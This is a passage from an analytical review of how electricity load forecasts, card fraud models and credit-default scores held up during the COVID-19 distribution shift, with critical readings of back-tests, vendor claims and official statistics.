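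The New York networks' errors grew proportionally much less than those of the French model, whose average error over the whole twelve weeks was about 2.7 times its earlier level. The gap is smaller in percentage points, with errors rising by 1.5 to 2.1 points for New York and 2.4 for France. The French ratio is large partly because the model was so accurate before.

The timing was different too. In New York, the highest daily errors, above 10%, came in May, 40 to 60 days after the order. A ten-week average does not show this, and a team that cut back its monitoring after tolerable errors in April would have missed the highest ones.

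Forecast accuracy fell more in New York City. Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, tested three models on the city's demand from January to 21 March and from then until the end of June. Between the two periods, the error rose from 3.10% to 8.63% for a neural network, from 2.84% to 8.20% for a random forest, and from 4.54% to 10.79% for a support vector machine. Demand also fell further in the city than in the state. According to Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the state's peak demand was down about 9% in March, while the city saw reductions of up to 21% in April. The city test also ran a month longer, into the summer.

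Updating the city models with new observations made little difference. The neural network's error went from 8.63% to 8.73%, whereas fine-tuning in France had cut the error by more than 40%. One likely reason is that the French researchers repeated the adjustment every day. The New York test is set on 21 March, and if the update happened only then, it could use at most two weeks of disturbed data, all from before the stay-at-home order.

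### Adding data on how people moved

The standard inputs don't directly measure whether people are staying at home, so several researchers added mobility data, which phone and mapping companies compile from their users' movements. For New York City, Ruan and colleagues kept the old model and added a correction based on the previous day's mobility. The neural network's error fell from 8.63% to 5.25%, the random forest's from 8.20% to 6.15%, and the support vector machine's from 10.79% to 6.84%.

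It's less clear that the mobility data itself caused the improvement. A correction based on electricity prices reduced the neural network's error to 6.22%, achieving more than two thirds of the reduction from mobility data. The models were predicting too much demand, so almost any correction fitted to their recent errors would have lowered the forecasts and helped. The study doesn't compare mobility with the simplest such correction, which would subtract the average recent error and use no new data.

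Chen and colleagues tested mobility data more widely, in twelve American and European regions. Their baseline was a neural network trained on data from 2018 and 2019. In the first half of May 2020, its error ranged from 6.55% in Boston to 22.71% in France, compared with a typical 2–4% before the pandemic. Retraining it on data from mid-February to the end of April increased its error in seven of the twelve regions. Adding mobility data to the retrained network brought the error below the baseline's in all twelve, to between 1.85% and 8.74%.

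The best version also shared what it learned between regions. For example, the neural networks for Seattle, Chicago, Boston and the Mid-Atlantic area shared their first three layers but had separate final layers. The shared layers learned from all four regions how load responds to movement, and the final layers adapted this to each region's mix of homes and businesses. This makes up for a short history, because places that closed and reopened at different times provide examples of many levels of activity. Errors fell to between 1.59% and 5.24%, a reported average improvement by a factor of 3.98 over the baseline.

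That factor depends on a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues present their original network as a stand-in for the models that operators use, but its French error of 22.71% is about seven times the 3.12% of EDF's frozen model over a period that includes the same two weeks. The pre-pandemic range of 2–4% is a general industry figure, and the researchers give no 2019 test of the same twelve networks, so the fall in the networks' performance is unknown.

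Wang and Wang found little benefit from adding mobility data, and two of their three networks had larger errors with it than without it. They report a slight improvement because they compare all three networks with mobility data (4.84%, 5.21% and 5.26%) against the weakest of the original networks (5.32%). Training the networks only on weekends from before the order, with no pandemic data, worked better and gave errors of 4.04%, 3.85% and 4.13%. COVID-19 case counts were the least useful addition and pushed two networks' errors above 7%.

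### Forecasts that held up

The operators' published forecasts, which staff could adjust, worsened much less than back-tested models that were left unchanged. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared day-ahead forecast errors in seven American electricity markets with those in the same months of 2019. The average error was 3.1% in April 2020, against 2.6% a year earlier, and 3.1% in May, against 2.4%. By June the errors in the two years were equal, and in early July the error was lower in 2020.

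The averages hide large differences between markets. The error more than doubled in the Midwestern market in April, from 1.3% to 3.0%, and in California in May, from 2.7% to 6.0%. In New York, however, the operator's error was lower in 2020 than in 2019 in every month from March to July.

Agdas and Barooah (2020), in *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply*, seem to contradict this. They found that New York's forecast errors grew in the four weeks after the stay-at-home order and returned to normal by May, while Florida's had not recovered. They compared distributions of hourly errors over different dates, which may explain why they disagree with Ruan and colleagues about whether 2020 was worse than 2019. The two papers agree well on how errors changed during 2020. In the monthly figures, New York's error rises from 2.3% in March to 2.7% in April and falls to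 2.0% in May. April's error was higher than March's but lower than that of April 2019, so whether a monitor detected a problem would have depended on which month it used as a baseline.

Germany is a similar case. Chen and colleagues report that its published forecasts for a random selection of days were 3.51% too low in April 2019 and 2.49% too high in April 2020. The error became smaller but changed direction, and that change could matter more to a producer than the size of the error.

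*Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied 13 groups of buildings in and around Melbourne's city centre. Models that were trained on three months of data and then left fixed performed poorly, though part of the difficulty was that three months of data can't cover a full year of seasons. Models that updated after every hourly reading had smaller errors during lockdown than before it, perhaps because half-empty buildings use electricity more regularly. Conditions after a large distribution shift can therefore be easier to predict than those before it, once a model has data from them.

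Results from Portugal suggest that the choice of model also matters. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) compared three types of neural network, whose best versions had errors of 2.00%, 2.09% and 2.24% on 2019 data. When the researchers retrained them on data up to 2018 and tested them on 2020, errors rose most in spring, but the network that had ranked last in 2019 lost much less accuracy than the other two. The researchers suggest that this was because it had fitted the old patterns less closely. With only three networks and one shock, the result could be chance, but in this case the pre-deployment ranking did not predict robustness.

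*Interval Load Forecasting for Individual Households* (Skala, Elgalhud and colleagues, 2023) also found no major change in forecast accuracy during lockdown, but it is weak evidence of resilience. It studied four Canadian households with electric cars, and average errors were above 60% with or without the lockdown months because car charging is so irregular. The lockdown models also already had about ten weeks of lockdown data before the test began.

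### How long the corrections lasted

A correction fitted to the first weeks of a shock can fail when conditions change again. The Italian correction failed for this reason, and so did others. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the retrained networks were much less accurate in the second week of May than in the first, with or without mobility data. Only the networks with shared layers stayed accurate in both weeks. Wang and Wang added each new week of lockdown data to their training set, but errors rose sharply in the seventh week, which they attribute to the data from the sixth.

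The same mistake causes larger errors over longer horizons. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, forecast hourly load up to a year ahead. Their model includes a term for the general level of demand, which it carries forward unchanged because economic changes usually persist. Forecasts made in spring 2020 therefore projected the lockdown level far into the following year. French demand returned almost to its old level within weeks of reopening, so the forecasts stayed too low for months. The average French error across all the forecasts in the study, most of them from other years, was 3.76 GW with this term and 3.53 GW without it.

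The researchers then built a version that included the start and end dates of the lockdowns. They call it an oracle because nobody making a forecast in April 2020 could have known when restrictions would end or return. It was the most accurate of the three versions in Germany, but in France, with an error of 3.60 GW, it did worse than the model that ignored changes in the level of demand.

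## Tests of payment fraud models

Fraudsters change their methods to get past fraud models, unlike electricity users, who don't try to defeat load forecasts. Fraud models are also harder to study because banks keep their payment data secret, so outsiders can't run their own back-tests. The available evidence for 2020 consists of one academic back-test, several accounts by companies with a commercial interest, and official fraud statistics.

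### How a model scores a payment

Many card fraud models are collections of decision trees. The one at American Express has more than 1,000, according to Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021). Each tree is a series of questions, such as whether the cardholder has used this shop in the past six months, or whether the amount is unusually high. The model combines the answers into a probability of fraud. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the bank declines the payment and texts the customer to ask whether it was genuine.

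A fraud model can miss a fraudulent payment or flag a legitimate one. The industry calls a bank's refusal of a legitimate payment a false decline, and the ABA Banking Journal (2020) reported that one in six cardholders had experienced one. Lowering the fraud score at which a bank declines payments catches more fraud but also causes more false declines. A bank whose model has got worse can therefore keep its fraud losses steady by declining more legitimate payments.

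Honest customers' behaviour matters as much as fraudsters' because honest customers make almost all the payments. Suppose 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the model flags 120 of those and 0.3% of the honest ones, or about 300. Its precision is 29%. Now suppose shops close and people buy from websites they have never used, while fraudsters behave as before. If the model then flags 1% of honest payments, or about 1,000, its precision falls to 11%.

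*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, by researchers at Booking.com, calls this natural drift and contrasts it with adversarial drift, in which fraudsters modify an attack until it works and then use it more often. They also retry old attacks occasionally to test the defences. In 2020 both kinds of drift happened at once. Pedro Bizarro, co-founder of the fraud detection company Feedzai, told Kahn (2020), in *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them*, that thieves used to buy expensive items such as airline tickets. With few tickets on sale, they turned to "sugar and rice" fraud, using stolen card numbers to buy groceries. Honest customers were moving their grocery shopping online in the same weeks, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. Kahn also quotes an executive at the security company Avast, who warned that skilled attackers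 may set off false alarms on purpose so that analysts learn to ignore the alarms.

A bank that automatically blocks a payment usually doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent. To find out, a bank can approve a small random share of payments whatever their score, as the Booking.com researchers describe, but this knowingly lets some fraud through. A bank that tightened its controls in April 2020 without such a sample had no direct way to count the honest customers it turned away.

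### A French model trained on 2018 and 2019

*Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) used 480 million online card payments that a major French bank recorded from 2018 to 2021. Each payment has 145 features, such as the amount, the currency and averages of the card's recent payments. The researchers removed cards with fewer than 50 payments and cards with too much fraud, then studied payments from two unnamed countries, 3 million from one and 20 million from the other.

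Their main model was LightGBM, a widely used program that builds decision trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. They trained it on 75% of the payments from 2018–2019 and tested it on the other 25%. They then tested it, without retraining, on all the payments from 2020–2021, and averaged the results over ten splits of the data.

Besides AUC, they measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which shows the model's precision at each level of recall as the threshold is loosened. The area is 100% for a perfect ranking and roughly equal to the share of payments that are fraudulent for a random one, because any random selection of payments contains fraud at about the average rate.

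The table compares LightGBM with four of the eight anomaly detectors in the study. Each cell gives the score for 2018–2019, then the score for 2020–2021.

| Model | AUC, country A | AUPRC, country A | AUC, country B | AUPRC, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.90, 0.66 | 18.7%, 0.3% | 0.94, 0.76 | 34.8%, 2.7% |
| ECOD | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.40%, 0.25% | 0.54, 0.52 | 1.09%, 0.76% |
| Isolation forest | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.43%, 0.23% | 0.61, 0.47 | 1.35%, 0.67% |
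| Nearest neighbours | 0.69, 0.56 | 0.51%, 0.18% | 0.66, 0.49 | 1.58%, 0.63% |
| GOAD | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.17%, 0.17% | 0.50, 0.64 | 0.67%, 1.03% |

A bank can act only on the payments at the very top of the ranking, so an AUC of 0.66 or 0.76 may still be too low to be useful. Thimonier and colleagues also set the threshold so that the model flagged exactly as many payments as there were frauds. For every 1,000 flags in country A, about 215 were correct in 2018–2019 and seven in 2020–2021. In country B, the number fell from about 170 to five.

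Anomaly detectors learn only from legitimate payments and give high scores to anything unusual. In theory, they should cope better when fraudsters change their methods, because a new kind of fraud is unusual too. But this assumes that only the fraudsters change. When honest customers change their buying habits, their purchases also look unusual.

In the test, most of the detectors lost less performance than LightGBM, but they had performed poorly to begin with. ECOD, which scores a payment by how extreme its values are, did almost as well in country A as before, but was poor in both periods. A bank that chose its model by the smallest drop in score would therefore have chosen a poor one. Even after its collapse, LightGBM had a higher AUC and AUPRC than all eight detectors in both countries. Isolation forest did have higher precision in country B, where 13 of every 1,000 payments it flagged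 were fraudulent, compared with five for LightGBM.

### Whether the pandemic caused the collapse

In their paper, Thimonier and colleagues cite COVID-19 as an example of what changed payment behaviour. In a later poster, they attribute the shift outright to COVID-19 without further tests, although the data allow several other explanations.

AUPRC depends on how common fraud is, so it would fall if fraud became rarer, but that explanation can be largely ruled out. The bank keeps its fraud share confidential, but the share can be estimated from detectors that rank payments almost at random, since their AUPRC is close to it. In country A, GOAD was near chance in both periods, with an AUPRC of 0.17% each time. In country B, the detectors nearest to chance scored around 0.7% in both periods. So the share of fraud probably changed little, while LightGBM's AUPRC fell from about 110 times the chance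 level to twice that level in country A, and from about 50 times to four times in country B. AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of fraud, fell too.

A more serious problem is that the bank's data consist of two independently built sets, one for 2018–2019 and one for 2020–2021, and the break between them falls exactly between the training and test periods. Suppose the bank had renumbered its merchant categories for the second set, so that the code for jewellers now meant supermarkets. The model would then give high fraud scores to supermarket purchases, and the result would look like a dramatic change in behaviour. There's no evidence that this happened, but the results do suggest that something pushed honest payments to the top of the ranking. In country B, only about 0.5% of the payments flagged in 2020–2021 were fraudulent, no better than picking payments at random. Either a changed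 code or millions of unfamiliar lockdown purchases could have caused this.

Knowing when performance fell would help to decide between these explanations, but two-year blocks are too long to show it. Scoring January and February 2020 separately would be a simple check, because those payments come after the join but before most lockdowns. If the model was already failing in January, the pandemic was not the main cause. Thimonier and colleagues do not report monthly scores.

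The starting score is also probably too high because the researchers, like the airline's developers, measured it on a held-out test set from the same period as the training data. Every card in the data had at least 50 payments, so a thief's first four purchases on a stolen card could be in the training set and the fifth in the test set, which makes the fifth easy to catch. An out-of-time test on late 2019 would probably have given a lower starting score.

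Some changes would have happened without the pandemic. European law was introducing strong customer authentication, which requires online shoppers to confirm a payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a code and their own phone. According to the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means' *Annual Report 2020* (2021), the rules were due to take effect in September 2019, but firms were given until the end of 2020, and France added another three months because of the health crisis. By June 2021 more than 80% of French online shoppers had enrolled. Most of the changeover therefore fell within the test period. Strong authentication would have stopped some, but not all, of the kinds of fraud that the model had learned to recognise. Fraudsters were developing new techniques to get around it, according to the same body's *Recommandations sur le remboursement des victimes de fraude*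 (2023).

Fraud models can also lose substantial accuracy through ordinary ageing. Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, tested neural networks on 50 million online payments from Worldline, a payment processor. The abstract mentions the lockdowns, but the payments appear to date from 2018. A network trained on 61 days of data and never updated had an average AUPRC of 6.97% over the 70 test days. This was 31% lower than the 10.11% reached by a network retrained every day with a realistic seven-day wait for labels. The frozen network was about three months old at most.

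As a rough comparison, a model that lost 31% of its AUPRC every three months would average about a quarter of its original level over two years. The French model kept less than 2% in country A and 8% in country B. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found smaller losses in another set of fraud detectors, whose AUPRC fell by 45–49% over four successive test windows. Ageing could therefore explain much of the French model's loss, but probably not all of it.

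The study is good evidence that a fraud model with an excellent held-out score can become nearly useless on later data. It is weak evidence about how much of the decline the pandemic caused, and none about how quickly the decline happened. The decline is also larger than a bank would usually see, since few banks would go two years without updating a model. Amex updates its own at least once a year. Thimonier and colleagues, whose work the company LUSIS sponsored, reasonably recommend retraining after a shift, but they did not test a retrained model.

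### Amex and FICO

Amex's experience is unusual because the evaluation of its new fraud model, Gen X, lost validity before the model was in use. Gen X was ready in February 2020, and the team expected to finish the rollout in March. Tech Brew reports that spending patterns then changed suddenly, as shoppers went from one unfamiliar supermarket to another looking for supplies and people bought prescriptions online for the first time. Many of the model's assumptions no longer made sense, so Amex decided to overhaul it.

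In the meantime, Amex staff manually overrode decisions on types of payment that the old model was likely to reject. The overhaul was slow partly because so many other companies had moved online that Amex had trouble getting enough cloud computing capacity. Testing a single idea took up to a month. Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November and for all 112 million cards in January 2021. The job should have taken three months, but by then nearly a year had passed since planning began. Amex reported no serious problems after the launch, but gave no error rates for either model.

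Reuters' *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans* reported in October 2022 that, by FICO's own account, its fraud detection software treated a surge in online shopping as a surge in fraud and recommended that banks deny millions of legitimate purchases. About 9,000 financial institutions use the software, which scores payments from 1 to 999 and gives online payments higher scores because more of them used to be fraudulent. After the rise in online purchases triggered an alarm, FICO's analysts advised American banks to raise the threshold for reviewing and rejecting payments from 850 to 900. Scott Zoldi, FICO's chief analytics officer, said that habits were changing too fast to rebuild the model.

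Raising the threshold from 850 to 900 spared banks from reviewing 67% of the legitimate payments that had scored above 850. FICO did not say how much fraud also scored between 850 and 900. Zoldi also claimed that banks went on to detect 25% more of American fraud than expected in the first six months of the pandemic, and 60% more in Britain. The higher threshold can't explain this by itself, because every payment that scored above 900 was already above the old threshold. Investigators with fewer false alarms may have had more time for the real cases, or the fraud may have become easier to spot.

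FICO had an incentive to credit its monitoring team with preventing the problem. But a vendor gains little by admitting that its software would have blocked millions of good customers, so that admission is more believable than the detection figures.

### The case that models held up

Feedzai gave the most explicit account of a model that kept working. Almost three months into the crisis, it wrote that alert rates and fraud detection had not changed and that it had not needed to adjust any models or thresholds. It attributed this to customers mostly doing less of what they had always done. Where they did more, as with groceries, it said the training data already included other people who shopped that way, as well as peaks such as Black Friday.

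This is plausible, but Feedzai sells these models and published charts without numbers. The post also describes both the alert rate and the number of alerts as stable while transactions dropped steeply, which is impossible. If payments fell from 1,000,000 to 700,000 and alerts stayed at 1,000, the alert rate would have risen by 43%. Feedzai also couldn't have known its full detection rate so soon, because reports of missed fraud can take months to arrive. In April, Bizarro had told Kahn that the company responded to changing behaviour by retraining on new data, and that five days of a large bank's payments were enough. Perhaps only some clients' models needed retraining.

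Visa's *How fraud is shifting and how to respond* predicted the opposite. Fraud tools flag spending that departs from a customer's usual pattern, and almost all spending did so during the crisis, so the proportion of false positives "inevitably spikes". The paper tells banks to expect their risk scores to lose some power and to update their models more often. It contains no measurements, comes from Visa's consulting arm, and recommends Visa's own risk tools.

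Ajay Bhalla of Mastercard, which also sells fraud screening, told Kahn that people had moved online but had not greatly changed what they bought, which brands they chose or how much they spent. Systems that also checked the delivery address and the device could therefore cope easily. NuData, a Mastercard company, went further in PaymentsJournal's *How has COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, arguing that people who stayed at home gave fraud models a more stable signal.

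These accounts conflict less if the models used different inputs. A person's first online grocery order departs from their spending history, but it comes from their usual phone and goes to their usual address. A model that relied mainly on spending history would have raised false alarms, while one that relied on devices and addresses might have improved. Some banks certainly had trouble. In the week of 4–10 April, the trade publication Risk.net ran *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems*, which *Fraud, reporting delays and problems for passive funds* (2020) summarises as machine learning systems producing false positives.

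FICO's *Is COVID-19 Leading to More Food Delivery Fraud?* reported that fraudulent spending on the four largest American delivery services rose by 49% between January and July 2020, while honest spending rose by 97%. Fraud per honest dollar therefore fell by about a quarter. This decline does not show that any model stayed accurate. If anything, it helps to explain the false alarms, because a model that had learned January's risk would have overestimated July's. The post ends by describing FICO's models as "a step ahead of fraudsters", but does not mention the millions of purchases that its software had flagged for denial.

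### False declines and official figures

The best-known figures on false declines come from CMSPI, a payments research firm. American Banker's *New fraud controls increased false declines online* reports the firm's estimates that 85% of attempted online payments went through, compared with 97% in shops, and that about 20% of the rejected online payments were false positives. That would be roughly three wrongly declined payments in every 100 attempts. The article gives no figure from before the pandemic, so it can't show the increase its headline claims. It also attributes the problem to banks tightening their controls too far, a human decision that can happen even when the model is working normally.

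Official statistics show no surge in successful card fraud in Europe. The French observatory found that the fraud rate on remote card payments barely changed in 2020, at 0.174%, although the value of online payments grew by 8%. The European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* reports that the value of fraud on European cards fell by 7.7% in 2020, almost in line with the 6.9% fall in payments. It fell by another 11.2% in 2021 while payments grew by 12.3%, and the bank attributes much of that decline to strong authentication.

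A stable fraud rate doesn't show that the models still worked well, because it measures the fraud that got past the models, the staff's manual rules and the authentication checks combined. If a model deteriorated in April and the bank responded by declining more payments, the fraud rate could have stayed the same while thousands of honest customers had their cards refused. Neither report includes the number of customers refused this way.

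Both sets of figures are also annual, so a single bad month might not show up in them. No bank, card network or vendor appears to have published a monthly series of a fraud model's precision, recall or false declines through 2020. The Worldline and Brussels researchers don't seem to have published a study with data from that year either. According to the companies, the first trouble came in March and early April, but their accounts don't include scores from before and after, so they can't show how far a typical fraud model's performance fell or when it recovered.

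## Credit scores and default models

Fraud usually comes to light within days or weeks, but nobody can check a default model until borrowers have had months or years to repay. In 2020 the CARES Act made checking harder for American lenders by changing which missed payments appeared on credit reports. Recorded delinquencies fell and credit scores rose even though unemployment reached 14.8% in April, which in an ordinary recession would lead to many defaults.

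A credit score is the output of a predictive model. The credit bureau Equifax uses lenders' reports on customers' debts and payments to calculate the Equifax Risk Score, which ranks people by how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. Higher scores indicate lower risk. *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper, tracks these scores for a large sample of American households. The average had stayed near 712 since September 2018, but it rose by seven points between March and September 2020. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, scores took three years to make the same relative gain. Low scores rose most in 2020, by 16 points at the 5th percentile compared with 5.5 at the median, while the 95th percentile barely moved.

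### Why scores rose in a recession

A homeowner who lost her job in April 2020 could ask for forbearance on her mortgage under the CARES Act. If the loan had been current until then, the lender had to keep reporting it as current even after she stopped paying. Ordinarily, the lender would have reported it as past due and her credit score would have dropped. Kowalik and colleagues estimate that a first missed quarter of mortgage payments lowered a household's score by 11 to 14 points in 2019. In 2020, a missed quarter under forbearance lowered it by only about one point.

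Some borrowers' credit records improved when they stopped paying. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that about 8% of borrowers who entered mortgage forbearance were already behind on their payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021). Lenders then reported the vast majority of them as current.

Non-payment itself rose with unemployment much as it normally does. In *Why is the Default Rate So Low?*, Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021) added borrowers in forbearance to those recorded as delinquent and found that the combined share closely followed the unemployment rate. In their county data, a 4.5 percentage point higher unemployment rate was associated with an extra 1.7% of mortgage borrowers being delinquent or in forbearance.

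Record-keeping kept the default rate low, but so did government aid, which helped many people keep paying. A family of four with an income under $150,000 received $3,400 in April 2020, and unemployed workers received an extra $600 a week until the end of July. Most of these workers received more than their lost wages, whereas benefits in a typical recession replace about 40%. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson found fewer borrowers delinquent or in forbearance where aid was more generous relative to local incomes, though they caution that this is a correlation.

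Credit card balances fell as well. Scores depend heavily on utilization, the share of a card limit that the customer is using. Someone who owes $3,000 on a $5,000 limit has a utilization of 60%, and paying off $500 reduces it to 50%. In Kowalik and colleagues' data, a ten-point fall in utilization was associated with a rise of about nine points in the credit score. Lockdowns had closed many places where people spend money, but low-income households' utilization fell even though their spending was back at its January level by the end of June. They were probably using some of the aid to pay off their cards.

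### How much of the rise came from forbearance

Federal Reserve economists disagreed about which of these causes mattered most. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) argued in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* that forbearance largely drove the rise in scores. They pointed out that scores rose most for borrowers with the lowest scores, and that these borrowers' delinquency fell furthest on mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt for which the law required forbearance.

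Kowalik and colleagues concluded that forbearance was not the main reason scores rose, because too few people used it. Households in mortgage forbearance that were not making payments made up less than 2% of the sample. If each had lost 13 points, the average score would have risen by 4.14 points between March and June instead of 4.4 (a difference of 13 × 0.02 = 0.26 points). Changes in card utilization could explain 40–45% of the rise for most households, and about 30% for the tenth with the lowest scores.

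This calculation is convincing for mortgages and the average household, but it leaves out student loans, which were paused automatically. It also treats forbearance and card use as separate causes. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reported that borrowers in forbearance paid down more of their other debts. If a household skips a $1,500 mortgage payment and puts $500 of it towards a credit card, its score rises because its utilization falls, but the money came from forbearance. Forbearance therefore probably contributed more than 0.26 points, and Goodman and colleagues may be right about the lowest scores.

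In the New York Fed's best-known figures, credit scores rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners who took mortgage forbearance and by seven for borrowers who did not, Insurance Journal reported. The seven-point gap does not isolate the effect of forbearance, because borrowers with low scores were more likely to pause their payments and low scores were rising faster anyway. Kowalik and colleagues compared households that had started in the same quarter of the score distribution and had been current until March. Those that stopped paying gained slightly less than those that kept paying (4.8 points less in the lowest quarter and 1.5 in the highest). The New York Fed's 14-point average may also be higher because it includes people whose overdue loans were reclassified as current.

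Whatever the main cause, a lender could no longer interpret a score in the usual way. Two applicants might both score 680, one after making six months of mortgage payments and the other after making none in that time. A monitor such as the population stability index can show that the distribution of scores has shifted, but not whether borrowers have become less likely to default.

### Wrong order and wrong level

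A default model can fail by predicting the wrong number of defaults or by ranking borrowers wrongly. Suppose a lender has 500 borrowers with a predicted risk of 2% and 500 with a predicted risk of 6%, so it expects 10 + 30 = 40 defaults. If 20 of the first group and 60 of the second default, the model ranked the groups correctly but predicted only half of the defaults. If 20 in each group default, the predicted total is right, but the model did not separate safer borrowers from riskier ones.

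Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual default rates. Poor calibration leads a lender to charge too little interest or set aside too little money for losses, while poor ranking of borrowers by risk leads it to lend to the wrong people. AUC and Gini measure only the ranking.

*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) compared a conventional credit score with a deep learning model. The score became much worse at ranking borrowers by risk during the 2007–2009 recession, while the deep learning model ranked them about as well as before. But at the height of the crisis, somewhat more borrowers defaulted than the deep learning model had predicted.

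Inflated scores can also make a lender underestimate defaults and rank borrowers wrongly. If everyone's score rises by seven points and nobody's true risk changes, the ranking stays the same, but borrowers who now score 660 would previously have scored 653. A lender that relies on its 2018 records for borrowers with 660 will therefore expect too few defaults. If some scores rise by 14 points and others don't rise at all, some risky borrowers will also rank above safer ones.

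### A back-test on Fannie Mae mortgages

The clearest evidence about ranking comes from *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025), which uses mortgages held or guaranteed by Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys home loans from lenders. Its scores use seven facts known when the loan is made: the borrower's credit score, the loan's purpose, the number of borrowers, the loan size relative to the home's value, debts relative to income, the interest rate and the property type. A loan counts as a default the first time it is 60 or more days past due.

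Breeden built a logistic regression on each two-year period and tested it on all the others. The table gives the Gini for each test. Where the build and test periods are the same, Breeden tested the model on the data used to build it.

| Score built on | Tested on 2016–2017 | 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2018–2019 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
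| 2020–2021 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 2022–2023 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The score built on 2016–2017 data would have looked very stable in an out-of-time test on 2018–2019, when its Gini fell only from 0.60 to 0.59. The Gini then dropped to 0.46 in 2020–2021 and recovered most of the loss in 2022–2023 without retraining.

The score built on 2020–2021 had a Gini of 0.47 on those years, hardly better than the older score, even though it was tested on its own training data. So the older score did poorly mainly because the seven facts predicted missed payments less well than usual in that period, not because the score was out of date. Retraining on fresh data with the same facts could have recovered only about 0.01 of the 0.13 that it lost. Adding new facts, such as the borrower's occupation, might have helped.

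A more flexible model could fit the pandemic better. However, boosted decision trees built on 2020–2021 data reached 0.52 on those years but only 0.42 on 2022–2023, compared with 0.54 for trees built on 2016–2017 data. A lender that rushed to retrain would have ended up with a worse model after the pandemic, much as the Italian correction made French electricity forecasts worse in their second month.

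Forbearance is a likely reason for the difficulty. Breeden's estimates show the pandemic as clearly as the recessions of 2001 and 2009, which suggests that the mortgage data recorded many paused loans as late, even though credit reports showed them as current. Some borrowers paused payments because they had lost their jobs, and others did so as a precaution. Either group may not resemble the borrowers who default in an ordinary year.

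The pattern also appears in mortgages from Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's counterpart, though the fall is smaller. The score built on Fannie Mae's 2016–2017 data had a Gini of 0.49 on Freddie Mac's loans in 2018–2019, 0.41 in 2020–2021 and 0.48 in 2022–2023.

The paper has serious weaknesses. It describes its data as loans made up to November 2019 and payments from January 2017 to December 2019, but its tests run to 2024, so this cannot be the data behind them. The same passage refers to an approach "described in the search results", but the paper contains no search results. Breeden also works for Deep Future Analytics, a company with a commercial interest in credit modelling. The paper promotes a correction for pandemic data, which looks better when the uncorrected scores perform worse. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish their loan data, so other researchers could check the results.

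### The age-period-cohort correction

Breeden's correction starts from the idea that a loan's risk in any month depends on its age, on the state of the economy and on when the lender made it. Loans from the same period are called a vintage, and some vintages are riskier than others. An age-period-cohort model estimates the three effects separately:

log-odds of default = F(age) + G(vintage) + H(calendar month)

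The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. F describes how risk changes as a loan gets older, G describes the quality of each vintage, and H describes how good or bad each month was for all borrowers. Any two of age, vintage and calendar time determine the third. A loan made in January 2018 is 24 months old in January 2020, so the data can't show which of the three causes a steady upward trend. Breeden settles this by assuming that H has no long-run trend.

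He then builds the credit score with F and H already in the formula:

log-odds of default = F(age) + H(calendar month) + the borrower's score

H separates the effect of a bad month from the borrowers' own risk. Suppose a lender made many loans to first-time buyers in 2019, and many of them missed payments in May 2020. Without H, the model may rate first-time buyers as unusually risky. Including H attributes the general rise in missed payments to the month, so the model rates first-time buyers as riskier only if they did worse than other borrowers.

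With the correction, the Gini of the 2016–2017 score on 2020–2021 data rises from 0.46 to 0.73. This gain is far less impressive than it looks, because Breeden calculated H from what actually happened in those years, which no lender could have known in March 2020. He calls the test an "ideal scenario validation" and designed it this way to keep errors in economic forecasts out of the results.

The hindsight also changes what the Gini measures. H adds the same amount to every loan in a given month, so it can't improve the ranking of borrowers within that month and can only rank loans in bad months above loans in good months. For example, suppose 2 of 1,000 loans default in one month and 10 of 1,000 in the next. A model that uses no information about the borrowers, but gives every loan in the second month a higher risk, has a Gini of 0.34 over the two months combined. This effect probably explains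 most of the jump to 0.73, since the correction made almost no difference in the calmer periods.

A fairer test is whether the correction makes pandemic data more useful for building scores. The corrected score built on 2020–2021 had a Gini of 0.59 on 2016–2017, 0.53 on 2018–2019 and 0.50 on 2022–2023, about the same as the uncorrected version or slightly worse. Breeden writes that the corrected pandemic score beats scores built on each of the other periods. That contradicts his table, where those scores reached 0.65, 0.60 and 0.54 on their own years. The correction may still help a lender predict the level of defaults under different economic scenarios, but Breeden doesn't test that.

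### Peer-to-peer loans in Britain

Peer-to-peer platforms match borrowers with investors, who bear the losses if a loan fails. In *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, Rau and Shuaib (2022) studied 591,400 loans of up to £25,000 that a leading British platform arranged between 2017 and 2021. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell more than three months behind within nine months of taking it out.

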